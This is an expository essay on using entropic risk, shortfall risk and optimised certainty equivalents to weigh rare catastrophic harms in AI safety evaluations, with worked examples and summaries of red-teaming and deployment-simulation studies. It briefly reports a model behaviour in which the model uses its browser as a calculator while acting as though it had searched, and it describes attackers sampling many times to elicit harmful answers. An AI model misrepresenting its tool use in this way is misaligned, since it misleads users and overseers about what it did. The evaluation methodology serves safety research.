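# Entropic risk and optimised certainty equivalents as summaries of rare catastrophic failures in AI safety evaluations

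## What an average harm score leaves out

A safety evaluation tests how often, and how badly, an AI model misbehaves. An evaluator gives the model a set of inputs and scores each reply for harm. A developer deciding whether to release the model can't act on thousands of separate scores, so evaluators usually average them. Ten small harms then count exactly as much as one harm ten times the size, which is often fine but harder to accept when the large harm is a working recipe for a nerve agent.

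Economists and actuaries faced the same problem with financial losses, and they developed summaries that give rare, very large losses more weight than the average does. The best known is the entropic risk measure, which averages the exponential of the loss and then converts the result back into units of loss. Shortfall risk and optimised certainty equivalents are wider families that include it. The mathematics of these measures isn't specific to money, so an evaluator can apply them unchanged to harm scores.

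### From a reply to a harm score

The inputs come from an evaluation distribution P, which might be a collection of hostile requests in red teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour, or a sample of ordinary conversations in a study of ordinary use. The model answers each input, and a judge (a person, a keyword filter or another language model) gives the answer a harm score X, with larger numbers for worse behaviour. The crudest judge gives only scores of 0 or 1.

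The average harm score depends heavily on P, the distribution of prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that GPT-5.2 produced disallowed harassment 19% of the time on prompts that OpenAI had picked because earlier models had failed on them. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, the rate was 56 replies in 100,000.

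The judge matters too, and more so when harm is rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the true failure rate, α, from the rate that an imperfect judge will report on average:

reported rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This is because it misses more failures than it wrongly flags on the first system, and wrongly flags more than it misses on the second. By the same formula, if the true failure rate α is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the reported rate is about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the flagged replies are false alarms.

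### Which input arrives, and which output the model samples

Language models normally generate text by sampling, so an input that gets a refusal on one run may get a harmful answer on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of an input as the probability that one sampled output shows the behaviour in question. A harm score therefore varies for two reasons: inputs differ in their elicitation probability, and the output to any one input is itself a draw. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the two with the law of total variance:

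total variance = variance across inputs of the expected score + average over inputs of the variance at a fixed input.

A model that fails on 20% of trials might fail every time on one-fifth of inputs and never on the rest, or it might fail with probability 0.2 on every input. The failure rate is 20% and the total variance is 0.16 in both cases, but all of the variance lies between inputs in the first case and comes from sampling in the second.

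The difference matters when someone tries the same input repeatedly. An input with elicitation probability p yields at least one harmful output in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the any-of-k failure rate is the average of this probability over inputs. With 49 tries, the rate is still 20% if one input in five always fails and the rest never do, but it is above 99.99% if every input has a probability of 0.2.

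In real models, an average failure rate can hide changes in how failures are spread across prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 malicious prompts through two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling configurations. As temperature (the setting for how random the sampling is) rose, the single-try failure rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that elicited a failure at least once in 49 tries climbed. Higher temperature had made many prompts less likely to elicit a failure and had raised the probability for others slightly above zero.

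Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a much larger k of 10,000 samples for each of 313 harmful requests. When they took only one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. After 10,000 samples, the shares were 74.0% and 63.9%. This gap matters mainly for persistent attackers, who will find harmful answers that someone asking once would usually miss.

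The evaluator must also decide whether to measure performance on these particular inputs or on the population behind them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. For safety, the relevant quantity is nearly always the one for the population, because attackers can use prompts outside the test set. Unless stated otherwise, X below is the score of one sampled output to one input drawn from P, so it varies with both the choice of input and the sampling of the output.

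### Failure rate and mean harm

The failure rate is the share of inputs with a harm score above zero, or above some stated threshold. Mean harm is the average score over all inputs. When the threshold is zero, mean harm equals the failure rate multiplied by the average score of the failures. A model can therefore fail less often and still do more harm on average if its failures are more severe.

Two invented models show what both numbers can leave out. The possible scores are 0 for no harm, 1 for a minor harm and 10 for a catastrophe.

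| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs scoring 0 | 95% | 98.9% |
| Inputs scoring 1 (minor) | 5% | 1% |
| Inputs scoring 10 (catastrophic) | none | 0.1% |
| Failure rate | 5% | 1.1% |
| Mean harm | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Model B scores much better than model A on both summaries. Over a million inputs, however, model A produces 50,000 minor harms and no catastrophes, while model B produces 10,000 minor harms and 1,000 catastrophes. Those catastrophes occur on one input in a thousand but account for half of model B's mean harm of 0.02. A model with minor failures on 2% of inputs and no catastrophes would have the same mean harm.

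Counting only scores above 1 as failures would give model A a failure rate of zero and model B a rate of 0.1%, but it would also ignore minor harms, so a model with minor failures on half of all inputs would get a perfect result. Evaluators could instead give catastrophes a higher score. Model B has the higher mean harm once a catastrophe scores more than 40. We return later to the dispute over whether evaluators should simply choose such scores and keep the average.

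Some people would refuse the comparison. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a catastrophic behaviour as one that must never occur in the real world, which, taken literally, disqualifies model B. But an evaluator can seldom show that a real model's probability of catastrophe is exactly zero. Evaluators therefore usually have to choose between models with small probabilities of catastrophe, and they need a rule for weighing those probabilities against everything else the models do.

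### What published evaluations report

Red-teaming studies usually report a model's failure rate as the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets the model to comply. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often leave unclear how many tries each request got, and that some compare how often one method succeeds at least once in many tries with how often another succeeds in a single try. Even when the rate is carefully computed, each request counts only as a success or a failure, so a vague hint counts the same as a complete set of instructions.

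Several recent benchmarks also score severity. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) test nine models on 989 prompts about financial crime and misconduct. Three language models judge each reply and grade any harmful disclosure as low, medium or high, with weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A disclosure lowers the reply's score in proportion to its weight and to the share of judges that found harm. A disclaimer reduces the penalty by up to a fifth, a safe alternative raises the score, and disagreement among the judges lowers it slightly. The final score is the average over prompts, and higher is better.

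Severity changes some comparisons. With the least random sampling, Qwen3-8B had a lower attack success rate than domyn-small-9B (86.7% against 87.9%) but a worse risk-adjusted score (−0.324 against −0.301). Despite its name, the risk-adjusted score gives little extra weight to rare disasters. The worst disclosure weighs only three times as much as the mildest. Under the published settings, a severe disclosure that all three judges recognise subtracts half a point, and one safe alternative that all three recognise adds half a point.

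*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider scale for dangerous scientific questions. Each question has a hazard level from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero; any other answer scores the hazard level multiplied by a factor between 1/4 and 1, which depends on how workable the answer is and how much it adds to public knowledge. GPT-5.4 refused 18.8% of the hazardous questions and Kimi-K2.5 refused 34.3%, so Kimi-K2.5 has the lower failure rate. But it has the higher mean harm, 1.796 against 1.440, because the answers it gave were more harmful, averaging 2.747 against 1.783 for GPT-5.4. A developer can clearly learn something here from mean harm that the refusal rate doesn't show. However, many middling answers can produce the same mean as a few terrible ones.

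OpenAI's Deployment Simulation works on P rather than severity. Williams and colleagues take ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model's deployment, with identifying details removed, and pick user messages at random. They delete everything after each chosen message and let the unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5 graders check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about tool use. The share of replies flagged for each kind is its forecast rate, and the researchers test the forecast after release by running the same graders on real traffic. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

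The forecasts were fairly accurate. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and deployment, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. Among behaviours whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The older test, built from troublesome prompts, covers only disallowed content, and on those categories the simulation scored 92% against the older test's 54%. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well as the simulation on the main preregistered comparison. The largest error for that model was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as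 though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

For catastrophes, the lowest rate the method can measure matters more than its typical error. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The technical paper doesn't give that figure, but it sets a higher threshold, about 1 in 35,000, for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour. This threshold assumes that the audit reliably notices anything that appears at least ten times in some 700,000 samples. Even behaviours this rare can occur often in deployment. Jones and colleagues estimate that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day, and at one billion, a behaviour just under OpenAI's limit would occur nearly 5,000 times daily. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as a complement to red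 teaming and tail-risk tests. Estimating rates too low to observe is a separate problem.

The graders also record only whether a behaviour occurred, so the mildest and worst cases within a category such as violent wrongdoing count equally. The twenty separate rates do preserve far more information than one average would.

### Expectation, quantiles and Jensen's inequality

Mean harm is the expectation of X, written E[X], which is the sum of X's possible values, each multiplied by its probability. The failure rate is also the expectation of a variable, one that equals 1 when X is above zero and 0 otherwise.

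The quantile of X at level u is the smallest number x for which the probability that X ≤ x is at least u. At level 0.99 the quantile is 1 for both model A and model B, so it doesn't distinguish them. At level 0.9995 it is 1 for model A and 10 for model B. A quantile at a high enough level reflects the catastrophes, but the evaluator has to know how high to set the level.

A function f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. When f is also increasing, each further unit of harm adds at least as much to f as the unit before it. Such an f can serve as a disutility function, which states how bad each score is to the evaluator. Jensen's inequality says that for any convex f,

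E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]).

Because f is convex, some straight line touches its graph at m = E[X] and lies on or below it everywhere else, so f(x) ≥ f(m) + c(x − m) for some slope c. Taking the expectation of both sides gives E[f(X)] ≥ f(m), since X − m averages to zero. For a concave function, the inequality reverses. The function 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p, which is why the any-of-k failure rate was so much lower when a few inputs held all the elicitation probability.

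Squaring is the easiest disutility function to try on the two models, since it is convex and increasing for scores of zero or more. For model A, E[X²] is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the square of its mean harm is 0.0025. For model B, E[X²] is 0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.11, while the square of its mean harm is 0.0004. Jensen's inequality guarantees a gap between the two figures, and the gap is so much wider for model B that it ranks as worse than model A despite its lower mean. Taking the square root of E[X²] returns the results to the original scale, at about 0.22 for model A and 0.33 for model B. An evaluator with this disutility function would find a certain harm of that size exactly as bad as the model's uncertain one.

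## The entropic risk measure

The square root of E[X²] in the last example is a certainty equivalent, the sure harm that is as bad as the uncertain harm X. Every strictly increasing disutility function v produces one. The evaluator averages the disutilities to get E[v(X)], then finds the score c for which v(c) = E[v(X)]. When v is convex, c is at least the mean harm, by Jensen's inequality. The last step is useful because, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) explain in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, an expected utility can be interpreted only by comparison with another one, while a certainty equivalent has the units of the thing at stake.

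However, ranking models by E[X²] can depend on where the judge's scale starts. If it starts at 1 instead of 0, every score rises by one and E[X²] is 1.15 for both models. If it starts at 2, E[X²] is 4.25 for model A and 4.19 for model B, so model A goes from safer to worse even though neither model's behaviour has changed. Bäuerle and Rieder (2017), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time*, report that a certainty equivalent moves one for one with such a shift essentially only when the underlying function is linear or exponential. The linear function gives mean harm again, which leaves the exponential.

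### Exponential disutility

Take v(x) = exp(θx), where θ is a positive number. The certainty equivalent c then solves exp(θc) = E[exp(θX)], and taking logarithms gives the entropic risk of X:

ρ(X; θ) = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θX)].

The parameter θ is the evaluator's risk aversion. Each further unit of harm multiplies the slope of the disutility function by e^θ, whatever the starting score. Economists measure this curvature by the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, which is v″/v′ for a disutility function v. For the exponential, the coefficient equals θ at every score. For x² it is 1/x, so moving the scale upwards unintentionally made the evaluator who squares scores less risk-averse.

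Taking the logarithm and dividing by θ both preserve order, so ranking models by entropic risk is the same as ranking them by the mean of exp(θX). An evaluator who only wants a ranking can therefore replace each score x with exp(θx) and take the average. After this rescoring, a catastrophe adds about 16 times as much as a minor harm at θ = 0.1 and about 227 times as much at θ = 0.5. The two models break even at 40 times, so model B should look safer at θ = 0.1 and worse at θ = 0.5.

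It does. For model B at θ = 0.5, the mean of exp(θX) is 0.989 + 0.01 × e^0.5 + 0.001 × e^5, or about 1.154. Its logarithm is 0.143, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.286. The other values come out the same way:

| Risk aversion θ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (mean harm) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.082 | 3.14 |
| Very large (maximum) | 1 | 10 |

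The ranking of the models reverses at a θ of about 0.25. At θ = 1, the evaluator would prefer a model that does minor harm on every input, which has an entropic risk of exactly 1, to model B, which causes one catastrophe per thousand inputs. Whether that preference is absurd depends on what harm the score of 10 represents.

### Between the mean and the maximum

The first and last rows of the table are limits. For small θ, expand the exponential:

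E[exp(θX)] = 1 + θE[X] + (θ²/2)E[X²] + …

Since ln(1 + y) = y − y²/2 + …, the logarithm is θE[X] + (θ²/2)(E[X²] − E[X]²) + …, and dividing by θ gives

ρ(X; θ) ≈ E[X] + (θ/2) Var(X).

As θ goes to zero, the entropic risk approaches the mean harm. For small θ, it is approximately the mean plus θ/2 times the variance, which is 0.0475 for model A and 0.1096 for model B. At θ = 0.1 this approximation gives 0.052 for model A and 0.025 for model B, close to the true values. At θ = 0.5 it gives 0.062 and 0.047. The figure for model A is still accurate, but the figure for model B is about a sixth of the true 0.286, so the approximation wrongly ranks model B as safer. It omits the terms containing third and higher powers of X, through which a rare score of 10 has most of its effect. The approximation is reliable only when θ times the largest score is small.

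The mean plus a multiple of the variance is a simpler summary, but it can exceed the largest possible loss, as the actuary Hans Gerber points out in *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles* (1974). For example, if a loss is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the mean plus 0.3 times the variance is 5 + 0.3 × 25 = 12.5.

Entropic risk can't do this. If M is the largest possible score and p its probability, then E[exp(θX)] is at most exp(θM) and at least p exp(θM), so

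M + (ln p)/θ ≤ ρ(X; θ) ≤ M.

Because ln p is a fixed negative number, the lower bound approaches M as θ grows. For model B, p is 0.001 and ln p is about −6.9, so entropic risk is at least 3.1 at θ = 1 and at least 9.3 at θ = 10.

Between the two limits, entropic risk never falls as θ rises. If θ₂ is larger than θ₁, the function y^(θ₂/θ₁) is convex, so the result follows from applying Jensen's inequality to y = exp(θ₁X), taking logarithms and dividing by θ₂. An evaluator unsure of θ can therefore report entropic risk at the lowest and highest values of θ they would defend, and the entropic risk for any θ in between will lie between those two results.

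A low entropic risk also limits how likely severe harm can be. By Markov's inequality, the probability that X exceeds ρ(X; θ) by s or more is at most exp(−θs). For model B at θ = 1, this bounds the probability of a catastrophe by 0.00105, compared with the true probability of 0.001. At θ = 0.5 the bound is much looser, about 0.0078.

### Adding harms

If every score rises by a constant m, the factor exp(θm) comes out of the expectation and

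ρ(X + m; θ) = ρ(X; θ) + m.

A judge who marks every reply one point too harshly adds one point to each model's entropic risk and leaves the ranking alone.

Now let X and Y be harms from two independent inputs. The expectation of a product of independent variables is the product of their expectations, so E[exp(θ(X + Y))] = E[exp(θX)] × E[exp(θY)], and after the logarithm

ρ(X + Y; θ) = ρ(X; θ) + ρ(Y; θ).

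The total harm from a thousand independent inputs to model B has an entropic risk of 286 at θ = 0.5. The ranking is the same for one conversation as for a whole deployment.

This holds for total harm. If the evaluator instead averages the harm over n independent inputs before applying the formula, the result is ρ(X; θ/n), which for a large deployment is almost exactly mean harm. Averaging first removes nearly all the risk aversion, so the evaluator has to apply the exponential to individual scores or to their total.

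Entropic risk also depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose two inputs carry the same jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) and always produce the same harm. The total harm is then 2X, and its entropic risk is 2ρ(X; 2θ). For model B at θ = 0.5 that is 6.27, against 0.57 for two independent inputs, although mean total harm is 0.04 in both cases. It seems right for a summary of catastrophic risk to rise when failures occur together, but an evaluator who multiplies a per-input figure by the number of inputs will miss this increase.

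In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) identified every summary of bounded random variables that depends only on the distribution, gives a sure score its own value, never falls when scores rise, and adds over independent variables. The median is ruled out because it doesn't add, and the variance because it can fall when scores rise. The summaries that meet all four conditions are exactly the weighted averages of entropic risks at different values of θ, including the mean at zero and the maximum at infinity. Negative values of θ are also possible, down to the minimum at minus infinity, but they favour gambles over sure scores with the same mean, so an evaluator worried about severe harm would not use them. Earlier work had reached the same form by assuming that two variables with the same entropic risk at every θ must have the same summary. That assumption has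 no obvious appeal of its own, and Mu and colleagues derived it from the other conditions.

Half the mean plus half the entropic risk at θ = 1 is also additive, so additivity alone doesn't single out one θ. Requiring additivity over all variables, including dependent ones, is too strong, since the mean is the only such summary that satisfies it.

The theorem also requires tails thin enough for E[exp(θX)] to be finite. Scores from 0 to 10 always meet that condition. Harm counted in deaths or dollars might not, and if its tail is heavy enough, entropic risk is infinite at every positive θ. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that few alternatives remain in that case. It considers summaries that add over independent risks and never fall when a distribution spreads out around the same mean. If such a summary must also assign every certain amount its own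 value and work for every distribution with finite variance, it must be the mean plus a non-negative multiple of the variance. If it must work even for some distributions with infinite variance, it can only be the mean. A benchmark with a top score avoids the problem but treats all harm beyond that score alike.

### By category, then overall

Benchmarks often report results by category, such as chemistry or cybercrime, and then combine them. Let category j hold a share w of the inputs, written wⱼ, and let ρⱼ be its entropic risk. Then exp(θρⱼ) is the mean of exp(θX) within the category, and the weighted average of those means is the mean over all inputs. Hence

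ρ(X; θ) = (1/θ) ln Σ wⱼ exp(θρⱼ).

The evaluator applies the same formula to the category results as to the original scores, and the answer matches a calculation in one step.

Suppose chemistry questions make up 10% of model B's inputs and contain all its catastrophes, while the other 90% contain all its minor harms. At θ = 0.5, the entropic risk is 1.81 for chemistry and 0.014 for the rest. The formula combines these into 0.286, as before, whereas their weighted average is only 0.194. Gerber noticed the same gap in insurance. The premium for a policyholder drawn at random from a mixed group exceeds the average of the individual premiums, because the insurer also bears the risk of not knowing which kind of policyholder it has.

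The exponential also has to come before averaging when each input is sampled repeatedly. A model with a 0.001 probability of catastrophe on every input and no other harm has an entropic risk of 0.275 at θ = 0.5. If an evaluator first takes the plain mean over many samples for each input, every input scores about 0.01. The entropic risk computed from those means is also about 0.01, because averaging has already removed the variation between samples.

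Other tail summaries don't combine this way. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.99 is the average harm over the worst 1% of inputs, which is 1.9 for model B. Within chemistry, the worst 1% of inputs are all catastrophes, so the category's CVaR is 10. For the other inputs it is 1. Chemistry makes up a tenth of all inputs, so taking CVaR again across the two categories gives 10 instead of 1.9. This two-step result depends on how the inputs are grouped, and would be 1.9 if the catastrophes and minor harms were spread evenly over the categories.

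Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that this difficulty is general. They considered risk measures that move one for one with an added constant, never fall when losses rise, depend only on the distribution of losses, give the same value whether computed in stages or in a single step, and assign a positive value to any loss with positive probability. Only entropic risk meets all five conditions, with the mean and the maximum as limiting cases. Requiring convexity as well rules out negative θ. Without the condition on added constants, but with some continuity assumptions, every certainty equivalent qualifies, including the one based on squares, because all of them can be computed in stages.

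Their proof used infinitely many stages, whereas a benchmark may have only two. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that two stages are enough for the same conclusion, provided the agreement holds for every bounded loss on a rich enough probability space, not just on one dataset. They also question the assumption that only the final distribution matters. If the measure may depend on when information arrives, an evaluator can chain other one-step measures, including CVaR, and remain consistent. In a benchmark, the stages are categories, and someone who thinks failures concentrated in chemistry are worse than the same failures spread across categories could defend the staged figure of 10. But if the category boundaries were drawn mostly for convenience, it is hard to see why the overall result should depend on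 them.

Computing entropic risk in stages also commits the evaluator to a single θ. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that staged entropic risk is consistent when risk aversion is constant across stages, but gives only weaker, one-sided guarantees when risk aversion rises or falls. An evaluator who thinks biology failures deserve more weight is better off raising the harm scores for those failures than using a larger θ for that category.

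### Convexity and the unit of harm

Entropic risk is convex in the scores. For any λ between 0 and 1,

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y; θ) ≤ λρ(X; θ) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y; θ),

which follows from Hölder's inequality applied to the product exp(θλX) × exp(θ(1 − λ)Y). If X and Y are two judges' scores for the same replies, averaging the judges reply by reply never gives a higher entropic risk than averaging their two overall results.

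Sending half the inputs to model A and half to model B mixes their distributions instead of averaging their scores on each input, so this result does not imply a benefit from splitting traffic. At θ = 0.5 the mixture has an entropic risk of 0.178, slightly above the average of the two models' figures, 0.175.

What entropic risk lacks is proportionality. Multiplying every score by a positive constant b gives

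ρ(bX; θ) = b ρ(X; bθ),

so the change of unit also changes the effective risk aversion. At θ = 0.1, model B's entropic risk is 0.028 and it ranks as safer than model A. Suppose a colleague rewrites the same scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and keeps θ = 0.1. Model B now comes out at 31.4 and model A at 0.82, exactly ten times their values at θ = 1, and the ranking has flipped. The colleague should have divided θ by ten as well, since θ has units of one over harm.

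Readers therefore cannot tell from θ = 1 alone how cautious an evaluation was. SciHazard's scores go up to 5 and the disclosure weights of Dimino and colleagues go up to 1, so at θ = 1 the largest value of exp(θX) would be about 148 on the first scale and 2.7 on the second.

The certainty equivalent based on squares doubles when every score doubles, but, as we saw, adding a constant to every score does not generally raise it by that constant. Bäuerle and Rieder report that only logarithmic and power functions, including the linear one, give certainty equivalents that scale with the unit. Mean harm is therefore the only certainty equivalent that handles both changes. A risk-averse evaluator has to choose whether to fix the zero point or the unit. For harm, the zero point is often easier to agree on, which is a drawback for the exponential because it requires a fixed unit instead.

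### From insurance premiums to training losses

Gerber derived the formula by asking what premium P an insurer should charge to take on a random claim S. He set the expected utility of P − S to zero, which makes the insurer indifferent to accepting the claim. With the utility function (1 − exp(−ax))/a, the premium is (1/a) ln E[exp(aS)], the entropic risk of the claim. He then proved that premiums set this way add over independent claims only if the utility function is linear or exponential. His proof builds a Poisson-distributed number of claims out of many small independent ones. Additivity determines the premium for the total, and varying the size of the claims gives an equation that only linear and exponential utility functions satisfy. Goovaerts and De Vylder (1979), in *A Note on Iterative Premium Calculation Principles*, credit Gerber with a matching result for premiums calculated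 in stages and extend it to a wider class.

Insurers can also choose a to limit their probability of ruin. Gerber showed that a company charging exponential premiums with a constant a keeps this probability below exp(−ax), where x is its initial surplus. A company with a surplus of 100 that wants this bound to be 1% should set a at about 0.046. A safety evaluator has no obvious equivalent of the surplus.

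Engineers had adopted the same criterion slightly earlier. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace this use to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson on Markov decision processes, in which a decision-maker acts repeatedly and each action affects the next situation. Howard and Matheson replaced the expectation of the total reward with its exponential certainty equivalent and called the problem risk-sensitive, a name still used. The criterion remains popular for these problems largely because it is tractable.

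Discounting removes some of this convenience. Many such problems multiply later rewards by a factor below 1, and scaling rewards down lowers the effective θ in entropic risk. Applying the measure once to the discounted total therefore differs from applying it at each step. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, apply it at each step, partly because this can discourage an agent from entering dangerous states that a good overall result might offset. They also warn that the sign convention for the risk parameter varies between authors. Formulas for rewards usually have minus signs where formulas for harm have none.

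In machine learning the formula returned as a training objective. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) and its longer successor by Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, replace the average loss over N training examples with

(1/t) ln[(1/N) Σ exp(t × loss on example i)].

Tilted empirical risk is entropic risk computed on a sample, with t in place of θ. A positive t gives more weight to the worst-fitted examples in training, which can help when one class or subgroup is small. A negative t reduces the influence of outliers, which is useful when some labels are wrong. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) identifies the population version with entropic risk and cites Howard and Matheson.

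A harm evaluation needs only the positive side, and it compares finished models instead of training new ones. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) shows that the sample version of the entropic risk is too low on average, and this bias also affects harm evaluations.

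## Shortfall risk and optimised certainty equivalents

Entropic risk requires an exponential disutility function. An evaluator who thinks the badness of harm grows less steeply could use another certainty equivalent, but its ranking of models might depend on where the judge's scale starts, as happened with squared scores. Shortfall risk and optimised certainty equivalents (OCEs) remove that dependence for any disutility function. Both subtract a number m from the harm score X before applying the function. If every score rises by one point, m can also rise by one point, which leaves X − m unchanged and raises the result by exactly one point.

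In the formulas below, X is a harm, so larger values are worse. Finance texts use the opposite sign because their X is usually a profit. They apply the function to −X, so adding cash lowers the risk, and they define the OCE as a maximum instead of a minimum.

### Shortfall risk

Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, start with a test of whether a risk is acceptable. Take an increasing convex function ℓ that isn't constant, and a limit c strictly inside its range of values. A harm X passes if E[ℓ(X)] ≤ c. The shortfall risk of X is the smallest m for which the remainder passes:

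SR(X) = min{m : E[ℓ(X − m)] ≤ c}.

For a bank, m is the capital it must add to make its position acceptable. In a harm evaluation, m is the number of points the evaluator would have to subtract from the harm score on every input for the model to just pass. A model with a negative shortfall risk passes with a margin. A bank can raise capital, but a developer can't take five points off every reply, so in a harm evaluation m only measures distance from the limit.

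With ℓ(x) = exp(θx), the factor exp(−θm) comes out of the expectation, and the condition becomes

m ≥ (1/θ) ln E[exp(θX)] − (ln c)/θ.

A limit of 1 gives entropic risk. Any other limit shifts the result for every model by the same amount, so it can't affect the ranking.

For other functions the limit can affect the ranking. Suppose the evaluator squares any harm above the allowance, so that ℓ(x) = max(x, 0)², and sets the limit at 0.025. For model B, try m = 1 first. The minor harms then count for nothing and each catastrophe exceeds the allowance by 9, so the expected disutility is 0.001 × 81 = 0.081. That is over the limit, so m must be larger than 1. Above 1, only catastrophes matter, and the condition at the limit is

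0.001 × (10 − m)² = 0.025.

This gives (10 − m)² = 25, so m = 5. For model A, the condition is 0.05 × (1 − m)² = 0.025, so m is about 0.29.

A limit of 4 gives −1.95 for model B and −1.94 for model A, so model B now ranks as slightly safer. The ranking reverses at a limit of 1.15. As the limit approaches zero, shortfall risk approaches the maximum score. When the limit is very large, the ranking depends almost entirely on mean harm. The limit therefore has much the same effect here as θ in entropic risk, and the evaluator has to justify the choice in the same way.

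### Optimised certainty equivalents

Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced the OCE in 1986. Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, connected it to the newer theory of risk measures. For harm, the definition is

OCE(X) = min over m of { m + E[φ(X − m)] },

where φ is convex and never decreasing, φ(0) = 0, and the slope of φ at zero is 1. If φ has a kink at zero, then 1 must lie between the slopes on its two sides.

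For an uncertain income, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz interpret m as the amount that a decision-maker consumes today. For harm, m is the amount that the evaluator accepts in advance and counts at face value. Harm in excess of m adds at least its face value to the total, and if harm falls short of m, the evaluator subtracts at most the difference. Setting m too low leaves a lot of harm to be counted at more than face value, while setting it too high means accepting harm that mostly never happens and getting little credit for its absence. The OCE is the total at the m that minimises it.

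The conditions on φ ensure that an OCE is at least the mean harm. A convex function with φ(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero satisfies φ(x) ≥ x everywhere, so m + E[φ(X − m)] is at least E[X] for every m. A sure harm of 3 has an OCE of exactly 3, because the evaluator can accept all of it in advance.

When φ is smooth, setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

E[φ′(X − m)] = 1.

In *Stochastic Root Finding for Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Hamm, Salfeld and Weber (2013) use this equation to calculate OCEs by simulation. They first solve it for m, then estimate the OCE at that m. They found this more efficient than solving for m and the OCE together, because the equation for m doesn't involve the OCE.

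The function φ(x) = (exp(θx) − 1)/θ meets the conditions. The equation becomes E[exp(θ(X − m))] = 1, so the best m is the entropic risk of X. At that m, E[φ(X − m)] is zero, so the OCE equals m. The exponential therefore gives entropic risk in both families.

The equation for the best m has the same form as the shortfall condition, with φ′ in place of ℓ and a limit of 1. The best m is therefore a shortfall risk if φ′ is convex, while the minimum value is an OCE, and for most functions φ the two numbers differ.

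There is also a route from OCEs back to shortfall risk. Weber, in *Utility-Based Shortfall Risk & Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, shows that shortfall risk is the largest value, over all positive prices q, of

min over m of { m + q × (E[ℓ(X − m)] − c) }.

Here q is the weight on each unit of expected disutility above the limit. In the squared example for model B, the value is largest at q = 100, and the minimum is at m = 5, as before.

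Weber also describes adjusting an OCE's risk aversion by replacing φ(x) with φ(δx)/δ. The OCE then never falls as δ rises, and for a smooth φ it approaches mean harm as δ goes to zero. For the exponential, the replacement multiplies θ by δ. If φ consists of two straight lines meeting at zero, the replacement changes nothing, and the evaluator has to change the slopes instead.

### Conditional value at risk

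The simplest such φ is flat below zero and steep above it. With φ(x) = max(x, 0)/(1 − α), the OCE is conditional value at risk:

CVaR at level α = min over m of { m + E[max(X − m, 0)]/(1 − α) }.

Other texts call it average value at risk, expected shortfall or tail value at risk. Many label it by the size of the tail, so their 1% level is the 0.99 level here.

At level 0.99, the evaluator multiplies the expected excess by 100. The expression is linear in m between the possible scores, and it rises as m falls below zero or climbs above 10, so for model B only three values of m need checking:

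| m | Expected excess over m | m + 100 × expected excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.02 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The minimum is 1.9, at m = 1, which is model B's 0.99 quantile, known in finance as its value at risk. Raising m by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by 100 times that amount multiplied by the fraction of inputs whose scores exceed m. Raising m therefore lowers the total as long as more than 1% of inputs score above m.

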